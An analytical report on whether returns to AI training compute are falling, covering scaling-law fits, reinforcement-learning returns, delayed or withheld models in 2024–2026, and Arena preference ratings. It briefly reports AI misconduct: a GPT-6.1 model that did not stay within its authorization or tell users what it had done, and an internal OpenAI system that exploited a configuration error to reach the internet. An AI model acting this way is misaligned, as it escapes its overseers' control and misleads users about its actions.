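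On most of these tests, a higher score has required more pretraining compute, while in math much of the gain has come from better methods. Similarly, on MMLU-Pro, base models score close to the best post-trained models with the same compute, but in math they score far below them.

The test is less demanding than it sounds, because a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended coverage by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve, and most of the periods were only three months long. The curves also mostly held for models released as late as March 2026, again except in math, which is a stronger result. But the analysis counts only pretraining compute, so it treats two models with equal pretraining compute the same even if one also used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

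### Two arguments that size matters less

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Smaller models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker found this to be a systematic trend in two years of leaderboard submissions. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions and training a small model on a larger one's output.

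These examples are good evidence that methods have improved, but poor evidence about returns to compute. The small models are also newer, so the models differ in date as well as size. Parameter count alone doesn't determine training compute, since a model with 8 billion parameters uses as much as one with 180 billion if it trains on 22.5 times as much text. And a method that helps small models may help large ones just as much, which would raise the whole curve without changing the return to each tenfold increase in compute.

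Zhang and colleagues tested Hooker's claim and found that whether it holds depends on the task. Between the first and last dates in their data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. They conclude that small models have nearly caught up in math, while larger ones keep a clear advantage on tests of knowledge.

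Size seems to matter less in math mostly because scores there have little room to rise above 94%. If their equation uses the natural logarithm, doubling the size of a 13-billion-parameter model late in the period would raise the attainable score by only about 2 points in math, compared with 8 on MMLU-Pro. But it would cut errors by about 40% in math and about 17% on MMLU-Pro.

Gundlach and colleagues model a developer that always spends $1,000 on training and a rival that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods. With the constants from Hoffmann's original fit, the gap between their losses grows to about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten. Both losses approach the same floor, so spending more eventually gives very little advantage in loss. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that cheap models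 will end up close to the best ones.

The difference in loss shrinks, but the ratio keeps growing. When the gap is widest, the poorer developer has 1.9 times as much reducible loss as its rival, and after ten years it has more than 7 times as much. A small difference in error is hardly noticeable on a single question. But if a long task fails at the first mistake, a model with seven times the error rate can only complete tasks about one seventh as long. Gundlach and colleagues found a milder effect of this kind when they modeled tasks that require several correct benchmark answers in a row, with the richer developer keeping its advantage for longer.

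They also say that their argument may fail for models trained with reinforcement learning or on self-generated data, because those models aren't limited to imitating human text. Their evidence is mixed. The gap on MMLU-Pro between the best models and those in a fixed price range has narrowed. When they compared models by parameter count instead, the gap appeared constant or growing, though they call those data inconclusive. Their model describes the diminishing returns that scaling laws have always contained, and gives no reason to think that returns have recently become worse.

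### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov's regression is the most direct attempt to measure how much open-weight models improve without a better base model. He took all the reasoning models with a published base model and an ECI score, except for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his hardware. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text from after all the models' training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted:

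ECI = b₀ + b₁ · loss of the base model + b₂ · release date

The coefficient b₂ is the yearly improvement among models whose base models predict text equally well. The estimate is 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same era, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so b₂ equals 52% of their yearly improvement (95% interval 35% to 75%).

Most of that uncertainty comes from the 6.9, which could be 30% too high or too low. With the frontier trend fixed at 13.3, the interval for b₂ alone gives a range of 36% to 68%. The equation explains 90% of the variation in ECI scores, but a close fit doesn't show that it splits the gain correctly between compute and other sources.

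A sample of 19 is small, especially since models from one company aren't independent. Restricting the analysis to a single company changed the result noticeably, although 52% stayed within the wider error bars. Newer base models also tend to have lower losses, so the effects of loss and date are hard to separate.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of a base model's quality. If newer base models have improved in ways that their loss doesn't reflect, the regression attributes that improvement to the date, and 52% is too high. The choice of test text is a smaller concern, because Ivanov measured loss on code, web text and a mixture of other sources, and the headline result hardly changed.

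The 52% covers everything that raised scores without lowering loss, including more compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so not all of it is due to better methods. The other 48% combines larger pretraining runs with better pretraining methods. If compute produced 61% of the improvement in pretraining, as in the calculation from Gundlach's growth rates, larger runs would account for about 29% of total progress and better pretraining methods for 19%. Across the full range of estimates from Ho and colleagues, the share for larger runs could be 13% to 39%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has published how fast compute grew for these 19 models.

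Ivanov doubts, with good reason, that the result carries over to closed models. Open-weight developers have different budgets, and some may train on the output of stronger closed models, which the leading company can't do. The share of OpenAI's progress that came at a fixed loss has also changed a lot over time. It was almost all of the progress from GPT-4o to o3, but probably much less in 2026, when the loss fell steeply.

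### Why GPT-5 needed less compute

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how far post-training can replace pretraining. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Until late 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

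If a model's pretraining cost $200 million and its post-training cost $2 million, tripling the pretraining budget would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training budget would add $4 million. Epoch estimates that the new methods could match this model's performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the total cost. Epoch calls the saving a rough estimate, based on limited data and dependent on the benchmark.

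OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and gained even more. According to Epoch, it didn't because competitors were pressing and reinforcement learning on a large model takes more time, experiments and specially prepared training tasks than OpenAI had. If so, OpenAI chose a smaller training run for GPT-5 so that it could spend each additional dollar where it expected the most improvement.

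The claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 also covers only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 did. A chart of performance against compute would therefore show opposite trends depending on whether compute was measured by final training runs or by research budgets.

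Epoch expected this substitution to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Each further increase would then take as much compute as scaling the whole training run. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 fits that prediction, but better methods could also have caused it.

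### Returns to reinforcement learning

The industry has applied the word "scaling" in turn to parameters, data, reinforcement learning and the length of reasoning, as *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out. Returns to one can fall while returns to another remain high, so reinforcement learning needs a curve of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to find its shape. Their formula gives the share of held-out problems that a model solves after training with compute C:

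R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

With B = 1, the model has made 9% of the possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The first two tenfold increases each add 41% of the possible gain, and the third adds 8%. Unlike pretraining loss, this measure can therefore flatten quite suddenly.

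Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest, but this extended the curve only twofold. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports reliable predictions up to twice the compute in math, and less reliable ones in coding and planning. It also finds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, so a run that stops earlier gives little information about where the ceiling is.

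The ceiling is specific to the recipe, model and set of training problems. When Khatri and colleagues made the arithmetic in the model's final layer more precise, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Rounding error had made the earlier version level off, which an analyst might have mistaken for the limit of reinforcement learning. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so the value of a method can't always be separated from the amount of compute.

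A better base model helps too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that a much larger model in the same experiments matched the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. If returns flatten on a small base model, that is therefore poor evidence about what the same training would achieve on a larger one.

### Does the gain come from training or from longer answers?

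Reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason at length, which makes each answer more expensive. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025), Ord tried to separate the gain from this training from the gain from longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He first compared them at the same number of output tokens, then measured the further gain when the reasoning model used more.

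| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to training and half to reasoning. They compared the older model with the newer one, with the newer model's reasoning switched off. Ord objects that even without reasoning, the newer model's answers were about twice as long, so some of the gain they credited to training came from the extra length.

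Ord's correction is sound, and his percentages show how much of the gain a user has to pay for again with each question. They don't mean that 82% of the gain on MATH Level 5 would have happened without reinforcement learning, because the older model couldn't make good use of 30 times as many tokens. The gain required both the training and the longer answers, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

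Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) uses OpenAI's charts to compare the returns to inference compute and reinforcement-learning compute. On AIME, a math competition, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At the latter rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

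Ord argues that companies could accept such poor returns because they started out spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before cheap scaling of reinforcement learning ended.

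Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the slope was estimated from a few points read from charts, and that better methods can change it. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one called GRPO, though these experiments used far less compute than OpenAI did. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's ten-thousandfold increase to a hundredfold one.

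Ord's number is therefore poorly supported, but his argument about costs doesn't depend on it. Progress in 2026 doesn't refute that argument, because OpenAI's base models also improved rapidly that year.

Epoch also replies that the cost of any given ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to reach the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch acknowledges that cheap models trained on a stronger model's output tend to do unusually well on benchmarks, so the real fall in cost may be slower, but an ability that is expensive when it first appears can still be cheap a year later. Comparing frontier scores with scores at a fixed cost per task would show how much of the frontier's rise came from spending more on each answer.

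Even a fixed budget doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because models use extra time differently. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten models through 71 long research and engineering tasks, with four or five models in each category. Between an early and a late stage of the runs, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 because some models kept making progress, but the share still improving on a task fell from 83% to 48%.

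Any test with a maximum score would produce some of this, and an agent that has already found a good solution has less left to gain. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also diverged in formal mathematics after similar early scores. On system optimization, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had made at least 91% of their later gains by the time they had used 60% of the budget, while GLM 5.2 had made only 71.5%. Stopping every model at that point would underestimate GLM 5.2, so comparing returns to training requires scores at several inference budgets.

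## What can be inferred when a model is late, withheld or disappointing?

A late, withheld or disappointing model is weak evidence about returns to compute. The company that trained it decides when to sell it, at what price and under what name, and those decisions depend only partly on the model's ability. Several launches that people took as signs that progress was stalling look ordinary in later data. In 2026, developers also began withholding models because they couldn't control them well enough.

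### What moves a release apart from ability

Several things can change a model's date or name without any change in how good it is.

- Serving cost matters because a strong model may need so many chips per answer that it loses money on every customer. The company may then keep it for internal use, or sell a smaller model instead.
- Chip supply matters because chips that serve one model can't train the next. A shortage can delay a finished model or restrict it to the customers who pay most.
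- Rivals can bring a release forward. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, though the timing doesn't prove a motive.
- Safety tests and the law can hold a model back or take it away again. According to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026.
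- Pricing tiers mean that a company's newest model isn't always its best. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives Sol's price as a quarter of Astra's, so anyone who compared Sol with the previous Astra would underestimate the progress between generations.
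- Version numbers follow no rule about compute or ability. A company can save a round number for a big launch, or spend it on a cheap model.

### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that larger training runs were disappointing three leading developers, as Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* summarized. Unnamed employees supplied the details, which *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* lists:

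- OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training. But the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.
- Google's next version of Gemini improved more slowly than expected, despite more data and computation.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus fell behind schedule and performed worse than staff had expected, given its size and cost.

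The executives disagreed about what this meant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "There is no wall", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei saw no evidence of leveling off. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found a rival laboratory, thought the age of scaling had given way to an age of discovery. All three had a commercial interest in their answer, so their statements are weak evidence.

Orion's reported results are roughly what unchanged returns would produce. GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3, while outsiders estimate that Orion used about ten times as much as GPT-4. If each tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement, Orion should improve on GPT-4 about half as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. The expected improvement is smaller still because GPT-4 also had extensive post-training that the original GPT-3 lacked.

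Matching GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training is also unremarkable. Suppose Orion had 3.16 times as many parameters as GPT-4 and 3.16 times as much training text. After a quarter of its training, it would have read 0.79 times as much text as GPT-4 did in total. Under Hoffmann's formula, with Chinchilla standing in for GPT-4, Orion's reducible loss would be 6% lower than the older model's at that point and 29% lower by the end of training. The formula describes finished runs, and unfinished ones usually do somewhat worse, so one should expect the two models to be roughly equal at that stage.

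The employees' disappointment is harder to dismiss, because they may have seen internal forecasts. It would have been evidence of a broken scaling law if Orion missed a forecast fitted to smaller runs, but not if staff had merely hoped for another leap like GPT-4. The reported complaints included no forecast, loss or compute figure, so readers couldn't tell which it was. There were also other possible causes. Developers were running short of fresh text, OpenAI reportedly found that synthetic data made Orion too similar to its earlier models, and Reuters blamed some of the delay on energy shortages.

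Later events support Google's critics least, since Gemini 2.5 Pro took the ECI record in the spring of 2025. Anthropic's case is still unclear, because it never released a Claude 3.5 Opus. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, claimed in December 2024 that the model had turned out well and that Anthropic was using it privately to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The following month, Amodei denied that a larger model had played any part in training that Sonnet. Outsiders couldn't tell from the lack of a release which of these conflicting accounts was right.

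### Too little scaling to test

A real fall in returns would have been almost impossible to detect from the models released in 2023 and 2024, because pretraining scale barely increased. After GPT-4, developers mostly worked on making models of similar ability cheaper. Epoch AI found that most leading models of the next two and a half years used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

Suppose again that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 ECI points, and that this return then falls by 30%. A threefold increase would add 3.3 points instead of 4.8. That shortfall of about a point and a half is no larger than the ordinary scatter of records around their trend, so nobody could detect it. A hundredfold increase, like the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would fall 6 points short, which would be hard to miss.

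Nearly two years of similar-looking models can't establish whether pretraining had stopped working or its returns had held up. Many observers nonetheless concluded from those models that pretraining had stopped working.

### GPT-4.5 and Behemoth

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The company charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the GPT-4o prices. Altman said the company had run out of GPUs, so the model went first to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers.

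The larger model's loss fell by about as much as the scaling law predicts, and it scored 8 ECI points above GPT-4o. It was a poor product mainly because o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in December, already scored higher and cost much less. A company can get the expected return from a larger pretraining run and still find that it would have gained more by spending the money on something else.

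Meta's Llama 4 looked like a more serious failure. In April 2025, Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed Behemoth until the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta never released it. Many people took this as another sign that size no longer helped.

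Judging by Meta's own figures, Behemoth was probably barely a test of scale. It was a mixture of experts, so it used only 288 billion of its nearly 2 trillion parameters for each token. If it trained on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the amount that Meta gave for the Llama 4 data, its training took about 5.2 × 10^25 operations. That is only about 1.4 times the 3.8 × 10^25 used for the largest Llama 3 model. By Hoffmann's fit, that increase would cut the reducible loss by about 5%.

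Training Llama 4 Maverick took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, a seventeenth as many as the largest Llama 3 model. Its weaknesses therefore can't be evidence about the effect of using more compute. Llama 4 is better evidence that Meta had fallen behind in methods, since other developers were setting records in the same months.

### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro

GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in August 2025. The name led them to expect a leap, but OpenAI had already released most of the improvement under other names. In February 2025, Altman planned to fold o3 into GPT-5 rather than release it separately. He reversed this in April, partly because OpenAI wanted enough computing capacity for the demand it expected. If he had kept to the first plan, GPT-5 would have seemed a much larger advance, even with the same abilities and release date.

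Three months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite reception. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, credited better pretraining and post-training, and wrote that there were "No walls in sight". Yet on the ECI the celebrated model and the disappointing one made about the same advance. The ranges below come from differences between editions of the index:

| Comparison | Time between releases | Gain on the ECI | Gain expected at 15 points a year |
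|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 over o3 | 16 weeks | 3 to 5 points | 4.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5 | 15 weeks | 3 to 4 points | 4.2 points |

The score rose by 21 points in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, slightly faster than the trend. So the launch of GPT-5 was not evidence that progress had slowed, nor was the launch of Gemini 3 Pro evidence that it had sped up.

Gemini 3 Pro is somewhat better evidence about pretraining. Some outsiders guess that it and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 used 8 to 15 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. If so, they are the first models to combine a pretraining run much larger than GPT-4's with up-to-date reinforcement learning. Their good results count against the idea that larger runs had stopped helping. But Google hasn't published how much compute it used, and it improved its methods at the same time, so nobody outside the company can calculate the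 return on the extra compute.

### Models that companies withheld in 2026

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (April 2026) reported that one developer considered its latest model too powerful to release, and listed this among the striking facts of the previous 60 days. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview fits that description. Xataka reports that Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access only to a few organizations in a program called Project Glasswing.

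There were reasons to doubt that the model was simply "too powerful to release". That explanation is flattering, but the model might also have been too expensive to serve, and outsiders can't easily test a model they can't use. Xataka adds that restricted access protects a company from competitors. OpenAI had just broken up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it attributed partly to people linked to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

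In this case, later data made a hidden failure unlikely, since Claude Fable 5 held the ECI record by June. Xataka explains that in the 5.1 generation, Mythos and Fable are the same model, with extra safeguards in Fable for biology, cybersecurity and AI development. Such safeguards make capability harder to measure, because a public model that refuses cybersecurity tasks will score badly on cybersecurity tests even if the unrestricted version is excellent at them.

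OpenAI planned to present GPT-6.1 Astra at its developer conference in September 2026 but canceled the release the day before. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. The company told Bloomberg that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what it had done.

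Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Rojas, the company claims that it scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. These figures make it hard to argue that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because progress had ended. But they are OpenAI's own and describe a different model, so they don't prove that GPT-6.1 was better than GPT-6 Astra.

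### How unreleased models distort the record

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some wanted to reserve future ones for internal use. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that new safety requirements could slow releases.

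Mills doesn't put a number on "far more powerful", and most of her sources are anonymous, but some visible evidence supports the claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of math problems. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss series also includes an internal model better than GPT-6.2 Astra's base.

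A lag between internal and public models doesn't by itself make progress look slower. If every model reaches the public two months after the company finishes it, the public record rises at the same rate as the internal one, only later. The apparent pace changes when the lag changes:

public pace = internal pace × (1 − growth of the lag)

Here the growth of the lag is the number of months that it lengthens per month of calendar time, and it is negative when the lag shrinks. Over one year, some possible results are:

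| Lag at the start and end of the year | Internal pace | Public pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months, then 2 months | 15 points a year | 15 points a year |
| 2 months, then 5 months | 15 points a year | 11 points a year |
| 5 months, then 2 months | 12 points a year | 15 points a year |

If safety testing lengthens the lag between developing a model and releasing it by three months over a year, public progress appears to slow by a quarter even when internal progress is steady. If competition shortens the lag by three months over a year, it can hide a real slowdown of a fifth. If a company stops releasing new models, the lag grows by a month every month, and its public record stays flat however fast its internal models improve.

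Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one. Mowshowitz writes that after its stock-market debut, Anthropic was also in a quiet period until 14 December, during which the law limits what a company can disclose, so publishing loss figures like OpenAI's could be risky.

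### What the 2026 pauses could do to the trend

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Bloomberg reports that training resumed once OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet. If the pause delayed all of OpenAI's later models by 11 days, and scores rise by 15 ECI points a year, the company's best score at any given date would be about half a point lower, which is too small a difference to detect.

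Reuters reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and may extend it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. At a rate of 15 points a year, a six-week delay reduces that year's gain by 1.7 points, to about 13.

A pause by the leading company delays the frontier by the length of the pause or by the company's lead over its closest rival, whichever is shorter. If the leader is two months ahead and stops for six weeks, the best available model arrives six weeks late. If it is only one month ahead, a rival catches up during the pause and the delay is one month. A pause at any other company doesn't delay the frontier. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* cites Amodei's view that a few months often separate the leading American developers, so a six-week pause by the leader could delay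 the frontier by the full six weeks. Competition also makes long pauses unlikely. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that AI leaders believe no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

A single delay moves the line of records to the right but leaves its slope unchanged once training resumes. Other measures, such as reassigning staff, could lower the slope for longer. Mathur reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. With fewer people improving the models, progress might slow even if a tenfold increase in compute still improves them as much as before.

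Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build the next one, but this probably matters much less. If research goes 20% faster with the new model than with the old one, Anthropic loses between two and three days of progress by waiting.

These effects could appear long after their cause. A model that starts pretraining in January 2027 may not reach users until well into the year, and an analyst could easily mistake the gap for a sign of weaker returns. The analyst could tell the two apart by plotting loss against compute. If runs from before and after the pause fall on the same curve, returns haven't changed.

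### How long must a gap be to mean something?

People often become suspicious when several months pass without a better model. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader on the ECI from February 2024 through June 2026. Over about 28 months, that is one every 1.65 months on average. If changes happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of none in t months is

P(no change) = e^(−t/1.65)

The chance of going three months without a new record is e^(−1.82), or about 16%. No model in Epoch's data beat the record in the 12 weeks after June 2026, which had a 19% chance of happening.

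Even 16% overstates how surprising such a gap would be, because people notice the longest gap and ignore the others. Among 17 gaps at this rate, about three should last more than three months, and there is a 95% chance that at least one does. A commentator who announces a slowdown after every three-month gap would announce one roughly every ten months even if there were no slowdown.

A gap is evidence only if it is likelier in a slowdown than without one. Suppose that a real slowdown would halve the rate at which the lead changes:

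| Months without a new leader | Chance at the usual rate | Chance at half the rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 9% | 30% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 5% | 22% | 4.6 |
| 6 | 3% | 16% | 6.2 |

Someone who initially gave such a slowdown a 20% chance should raise that to about 38% after three months without a new leader, and to about 61% after six.

Releases also cluster, which makes long gaps more common than the formula predicts. Companies respond to one another's launches, prepare for the same conferences and receive new chips at about the same time. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro ended a wait of more than three months for a new record, and o3 beat it about three weeks later. If all changes of leader came in close pairs, the 17 changes would amount to only eight or nine separate events, about 3.3 months apart, and the chance of three months without one would be about 40%. If only some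 came in pairs, it would be between 16% and 40%. Each company also needs months to prepare a model, which spaces out its own releases and makes long gaps less common, but this probably matters less with several companies near the frontier.

A lucky score has a similar effect to clustering. If a model's ECI is 2 points too high by chance, rivals need about seven more weeks of progress at the usual pace to pass it. The count also ignores the size of each advance. A quiet half-year followed by a jump of 8 points is no slower than four small steps, though it adds only one to the count.

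Much longer gaps, such as the nearly one year that GPT-4 held the record, are harder to attribute to chance. At the later rate of change, a gap that long would occur less than 0.1% of the time, and only about 3% of the time even if changes always came in pairs. The pace in 2023 was therefore slower than it later became.

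## What can users' votes, complaints and spending show?

Users' votes, complaints and spending show what people like and will pay for, which depends only partly on what the best models can do. They can't measure returns to compute, because people choose between finished products that differ in many ways. They also often give conflicting evidence about the pace of progress. From August to November 2026, the top rating for everyday chat on the best-known voting site rose by 19 points, while the top rating for building websites rose by 131.

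### How votes become ratings

That site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 9.2 million votes on 427 models in its text ranking.

A plain average of wins would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating R such that

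P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Only the difference between two ratings matters.

| Lead in rating points | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| 20 | 53% |
| 56 | 58% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 382 | 90% |

This is the same logistic curve that links ability to benchmark scores, with one logit equal to about 174 points. The formula can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with the same other models. These links between old and new models weaken when Arena retires the old ones. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had, without notice, almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, so a trend over several years is less reliable than a comparison between current models.

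### How easy prompts compress the differences

A preference rating has no fixed ceiling, but easy prompts limit how large a lead a better model can show. Suppose an old and a new model handle 80% of prompts equally well, so each wins half of those votes, and the new model wins 90% of the votes on the other, harder prompts. Its overall share is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, a lead of 56 rating points. On the hard prompts alone, it would lead by 382 points. Even if it won every vote on the hard prompts, it would win only 60% overall and lead by 70 points.

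As models improve, prompts that used to be hard become easy. Suppose that each new model beats its predecessor on 90% of the prompts that are still hard, and that the share of hard prompts halves with each generation:

| Share of prompts that are hard | New model's overall wins | Lead over its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66% | 115 points |
| 20% | 58% | 56 points |
| 10% | 54% | 28 points |
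| 5% | 52% | 14 points |

The lead on hard prompts is 382 points every time, yet a chart of the ratings would show progress grinding to a halt.

People also bring harder questions once they learn that a model can answer them, which works against this effect. Arena also changed the mix of prompts in May 2026, when it began including votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). These chats contain longer and harder prompts and more coding, so a wider gap between two models after the change may come from the new mix.

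### The ratings in November 2026

Mehr News's *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026) reported Arena's ratings for 21 August, and IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported them for the last full week of November.

| | Everyday chat | Web development |
|---|---|---|
| Top rating in August | 1,508 | 1,691 |
| Top rating in late November | 1,527 | 1,822 |
| Gain | 19 points | 131 points |
| Votes the new leader would win against a model with the old top rating | 53% | 68% |
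| Lead of first place over thirtieth in late November | 45 points | 185 points |

Upward drift in the rating scale can't explain the gain in web development, because it would have raised existing models' scores too. Between August and November, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max only went from 1,669 to 1,671, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from 1,674 to 1,658.

Votes on everyday chat show no improvement between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and its Claude Fable 5.2, from November, which were rated 1,503 and 1,502 in late November. But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving unusually fast over roughly the same period, and Fable 5.2 came first in web development, where a vote depends on whether a whole site looks right and works. The tie in chat is most likely due to easy prompts. However, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was rated 1,527 by the same voters, so there was still some room to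 improve, and easy prompts may not be the only reason.

Even a narrower category can hide differences between models. On coding prompts within the chat ranking, IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed both Opus 4.6 and the much newer Opus 5.5 at 1,550 in early October. The coding category includes requests to explain an error message, which both models can probably do.

The ratings for OpenAI's models are harder to explain away. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as better at building websites, but voters rated it 1,761 (±14), compared with 1,764 (±8) for GPT-6 Astra. Given those margins of error, the newer model improved by at most about 13 points, enough to win 52% of votes against the older one. Users therefore saw little or no gain on demanding web tasks from one release to the next. This is fair evidence, but only about one skill over less than three months.

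Arena's ranking also leaves out withheld models, since the policy that LMArena (2025) published admits only those that are generally available.

### What else wins votes

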